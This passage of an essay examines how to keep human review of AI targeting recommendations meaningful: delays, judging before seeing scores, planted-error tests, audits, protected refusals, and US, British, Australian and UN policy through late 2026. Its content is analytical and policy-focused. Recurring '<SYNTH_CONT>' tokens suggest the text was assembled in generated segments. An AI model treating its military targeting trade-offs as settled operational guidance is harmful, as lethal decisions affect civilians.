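A delay may work better before the advice appears. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues asked 199 people to make decisions about meals with help from an AI. Some had to wait 30 seconds for its suggestion, some had to decide for themselves first, and some saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. As a group, these designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants also liked them less. Viteznik's five seconds would start after the reviewer has seen the software's recommendation.

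Engineers could also require a particular check before approval, for example by keeping the approval button inactive until the reviewer has opened an image taken in the past month. This would have addressed the error at Minab more directly than any minimum review time, although a reviewer can open an image without studying it.

### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees a confidence score of 94% may look for reasons to agree with it. To prevent this, the system can show the evidence first, record the reviewer's judgment, and only then display the score. Investigators could later see whether the reviewer had doubts and what changed his or her mind.

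Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested a similar procedure with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Radiologists who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's reading were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The procedure seems to make people more attached to their first answer, which helps only if that answer is good.

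Having reviewers give their own answer before they see the system's does not reliably make them stick to it. In the aircraft survey and in Holbrook's experiments, participants answered first, and many still switched to wrong answers. The procedure would be stronger if reviewers who disagreed with the system could not simply change their own answer and move on. A second reviewer could examine the case without seeing the system's score or the first reviewer's decision.

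A reviewer who cannot see the score still knows that the software selected this person, which is itself a form of advice. Police deal with a similar problem by putting a suspect in a line-up with people they know to be innocent. Analysts could likewise review flagged files mixed with files that the software had not flagged. This would double the work if half the files were unflagged, and it would require staff to look through the private lives of people whom nobody suspected.

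### Written reasons and separate approval

A commander could require a written reason for approving a target as well as for rejecting one. For example, the reviewer might have to cite the evidence that a targeted man still has the phone linked to him. At two minutes each, writing reasons for 1,000 approvals would take about 33 hours. Experiments on accountability give some reason to expect people to think harder when they must justify their decisions. An analyst in a hurry may still paste in the same sentence every time, though auditors can detect the repetition.

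Separating the people who find targets from those who authorise strikes also protects against deference. A unit judged by the number of targets it produces has a reason to approve doubtful ones, so its members should not make the final decision.

A second reviewer who relies on the same evidence as the first adds much less protection. If two reviewers each find 60% of errors and work independently, together they miss 16%. If they read the same misleading summary and overlook the same things, they still miss 40%. At Minab, the lawyers and planners may all have relied on one database entry. The authorising officer therefore needs access to another source, such as a recent image or an analyst who did not prepare the file.

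People may also check less when they know that somebody else is checking. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many errors with an automated aid as people working alone. Separate approval also takes time, and the second officer may know much less about the district than the analyst who found the target.

### Protecting people who refuse

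Reviewers who have found an error may keep quiet if refusing to approve a strike would damage their careers. Under a protected override, a strike would stop when a reviewer gave a good-faith reason for stopping it. It could resume only if a more senior officer read the reason and signed a decision to proceed. Superiors could not punish the reviewer for the delay.

Under the incentive model, this remedy has a weakness. If reviewers are never penalized for rejecting a target but might be for wrongly approving one, their safest course is to reject every target. Auditors should therefore check rejections too, and give more training to reviewers who often reject sound targets. A commander can move a poor reviewer to other work without punishing them for doubting a particular target.

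American law protects service members from reprisals for reporting what they reasonably believe to be violations of the law. An analyst who rejects a target because a phone may have changed hands is not necessarily reporting a violation, so an armed force would do better to explicitly protect people who reject targets.

Civil aviation provides some precedent. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The system has collected a very large number of reports on errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But it protects people who report after the event, whereas an analyst who halts a strike must defy a superior who is waiting for an answer.

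Armed forces could also remove speed and target counts from performance reports. Commanders would still need to know how long targets were waiting, but they could measure the queue for the whole unit and add staff when it grew. This remedy is inexpensive and removes the incentive the Israeli source described. Superiors could still shout at slow analysts or hold delays against them when assigning good postings.

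### Planted errors

An armed force can test whether its reviewers find mistakes, which it cannot tell from approval rates. Staff put recommendations they know to be wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. Airports use this method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

If reviewers stop 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated success rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If they correctly rejected 12 real recommendations in the same period, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which about eight got through. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Testing reviewers with 50 files that record the wrong sex, for example, would not measure how well they spot an outdated address.

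Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. People often miss rare objects in visual searches. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer of them after short retraining sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. They improved largely because they became more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. In a targeting cell, planted errors might therefore lead reviewers to stop more strikes that are sound.

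If a planted false target escapes from the test, somebody may attack it, as happened with a false track that interference created in a Patriot battery. The software must therefore remove each planted recommendation as soon as someone approves it, and an independent unit should control the test. These tests are much safer in deliberate targeting, where hours remain before launch, than at an air-defence console.

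### Audits, logs and published investigations

Investigators usually examine a strike after somebody complains, and a superior may examine a rejection because it caused a delay. Most approvals therefore go unexamined. Randomly auditing both approvals and rejections gives reviewers less reason to favor one over the other.

The auditors need a sample large enough to catch errors. If 2% of approvals are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors. With 300, the chance falls to 0.2%, but at an hour per file the audit would take 300 hours. Auditors also need information that was not in the file, or they will repeat the reviewer's mistake. They should repeat the audit whenever a commander lowers a threshold or changes a definition. The reported check of Lavender's names apparently did not allow for such changes.

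In the incentive model, doubling the chance that someone traces an error to its reviewer halves the number of missed errors. With the heavier penalty for delay, that number would fall from 80 to 40 per 1,000 recommendations. An audit could therefore reduce missed errors even in a unit whose commander remained impatient.

A useful log records the software version, the threshold in force, the evidence the reviewer opened, how long it stayed open, and any change of mind. Because Aegis kept its data, Rear Admiral Fogarty could establish that the Iranian airliner had been climbing. Logs are easy to create, but they can add to the pressure they are meant to expose, since a superior can use the review times to rank analysts by speed. Restricting that part of the log to auditors would reduce the risk.

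Publication lets people outside the chain of command check an investigation. In 2016 the Pentagon released more than 3,000 redacted pages about its attack on the hospital in Kunduz, while its findings on Minab were still secret in early December 2026. Armed forces have good reasons to withhold some details, and witnesses may speak less freely if they expect publication or punishment. The U.S. Air Force addresses this conflict by holding two inquiries after an aircraft accident. One takes confidential testimony to prevent another crash, and the other produces a public report. Holding two similar inquiries into a mistaken strike would cost more than holding one, but it would make secrecy harder to justify.

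### Delay that costs lives

Some checks would cause more deaths than they prevented. Suppose a commander has 1,000 targets, 100 identified as mobile missile launchers and 900 as fixed sites. Reviewing each for five more minutes prevents 50 mistaken strikes, at the same rate in both groups, and each strike would have killed five civilians. The check saves 225 people at the fixed sites and 25 at the supposed launchers. But if the delay lets ten launchers escape, and each kills three people, 30 people die as a result. The commander should then keep the check for fixed sites and drop or shorten it for launchers.

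The answer depends on the numbers. If each escaped launcher killed only two people, the check would be worth keeping for both groups. A commander who wants an exemption should therefore provide an estimate of how many targets escape during review, rather than only point out that some targets move.

Missile defence is the clearest exemption. Viteznik excludes systems such as the Israeli Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each shot. The human decision has to come earlier, when a commander chooses where and when to switch the system on. Crews also need reliable identification equipment and practice in recognising false tracks, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

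She also acknowledges that a country that imposes delays could lose time to an adversary that does not. That argument applies when both sides are racing to fire first, but it is weak for a campaign against houses or offices whose occupants cannot shoot back.

### Checks that become rituals

Adding a step does not guarantee that people will take it seriously. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario after the province made such checklists compulsory, and found only a small change, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been due to chance. The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist almost universally. They also started with a lower death rate, so they had less room for improvement, but the results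 are a good reason not to judge a procedure by how many people complete the form.

Warnings can lose their effect in the same way. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, and a doctor who sees dozens of pointless warnings may dismiss the one that matters. The officials who reportedly bypassed the warnings about old intelligence before Minab may also have received many pointless warnings, but the published accounts do not give the number.

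Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that oversight should be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". He warned that new American legislation might preserve only the appearance of human control unless it also created ways to hold people accountable. An armed force could test whether its oversight is meaningful by planting errors and recording which review steps catch them. It could then drop the steps that catch nothing and spend the time on others.

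### Directive 3000.09

Official rules require few of these remedies. The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define those levels. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

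That is a fair argument against applying the same rule to a missile interceptor and a bomb aimed at a house, but the Pentagon could set different minimum requirements for different kinds of target. Without minimum requirements, a commander can call a 20-second review appropriate, and critics have no agreed standard for proving otherwise.

Other, more concrete parts of the directive require realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and a senior review before the Pentagon develops or fields certain autonomous weapons. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and does not protect analysts who reject one. It also does not cover software that only recommends targets, so its requirements would not apply to a system such as Lavender.

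The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A defence official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. That position holds operators responsible without promising them the time or information they need to meet that responsibility.

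### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The new version must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). A weapon that followed a commander's orders could meet that condition even if the orders left no time for review.

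Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to a hurried revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons sooner or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

Just Security's article argues for a narrower update. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" chosen by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks. If drones arrive 20 minutes later and the formation has scattered, it is unclear whether they may hunt for the individual tanks. The article also asks how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps themselves. Answering both questions would help establish when a person must review the decision again.

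The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December no revised directive appeared to be public, though the Pentagon may have completed one without announcing it.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has tried to write rules into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House proposal would cover software that the directive leaves out. It applies to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Pentagon would have to set approval, oversight and testing requirements that reflect the risk, Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reports. The House Armed Services Committee's published subcommittee draft also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents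 and vulnerabilities.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed text in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists its main requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, receive adequate data about them, and intervene or switch to manual control. The systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The text would also create a repository of failures and near misses and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

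The records and the repository would help investigators find hidden failures, especially if near misses included strikes on wrong targets that a reviewer had stopped. The listed requirements do not include a minimum review time or protection for someone who refuses a strike. The committee assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

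The text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. As published, the bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make the Pentagon classify autonomous weapons and AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need to limit harm to civilians and its own personnel. That could lead to the graded standards the directive lacks. The committee also drew on Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A rival proposal by Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

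Kelly's measure would do less than O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) claim in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. They write that it would in effect override Trump's memorandum by keeping people in the kill chain. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than a directive, but this one would repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill as a whole because of its cost and the administration's conduct over Iran.

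The Senate bill then stalled. A motion to open debate received 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had still only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). That month the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged members to include strong limits in the final bill.

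The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text dated 8 December, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. As of that date, none of the 2027 proposals was law, and it was uncertain whether the provisions on human judgment would become law. The previous year's act does contain a provision on waivers of the autonomous-weapons policy, which the Institute for Law & AI counts among the act's notable parts.

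### British and Australian policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but does not specify how much. In 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a set of mandatory internal rules that cover all its uses of AI, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. The rules make senior officers answerable for managing the risks, but do not set a general minimum review time.

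In 2019, Australia described to the United Nations a "system of control" that begins with design and legal review and continues through testing, training and rules of engagement. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), later published by Australian defence scientists, includes a checklist and a risk matrix for project teams, offered as advice rather than binding policy. This approach could catch a faulty threshold before a war starts, when changing it is easiest, but it gives less help to an analyst whose commander removes a check halfway through a campaign.

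### United Nations talks and the November statements

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. A group of experts began annual meetings after a decision in 2016, and the UN later set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement. Just Security attributes the lack of an agreement partly to disagreement over definitions. The experts' draft has referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it covers only autonomous weapons, so even a treaty adopted on those terms might not apply to decision-support systems.

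Voluntary declarations have a wider scope. In 2023, the United States launched one under which governments should train people who use or approve military AI to guard against automation bias. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. Reuters reported that the United States and China did not sign.

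The United States and China have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

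Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).
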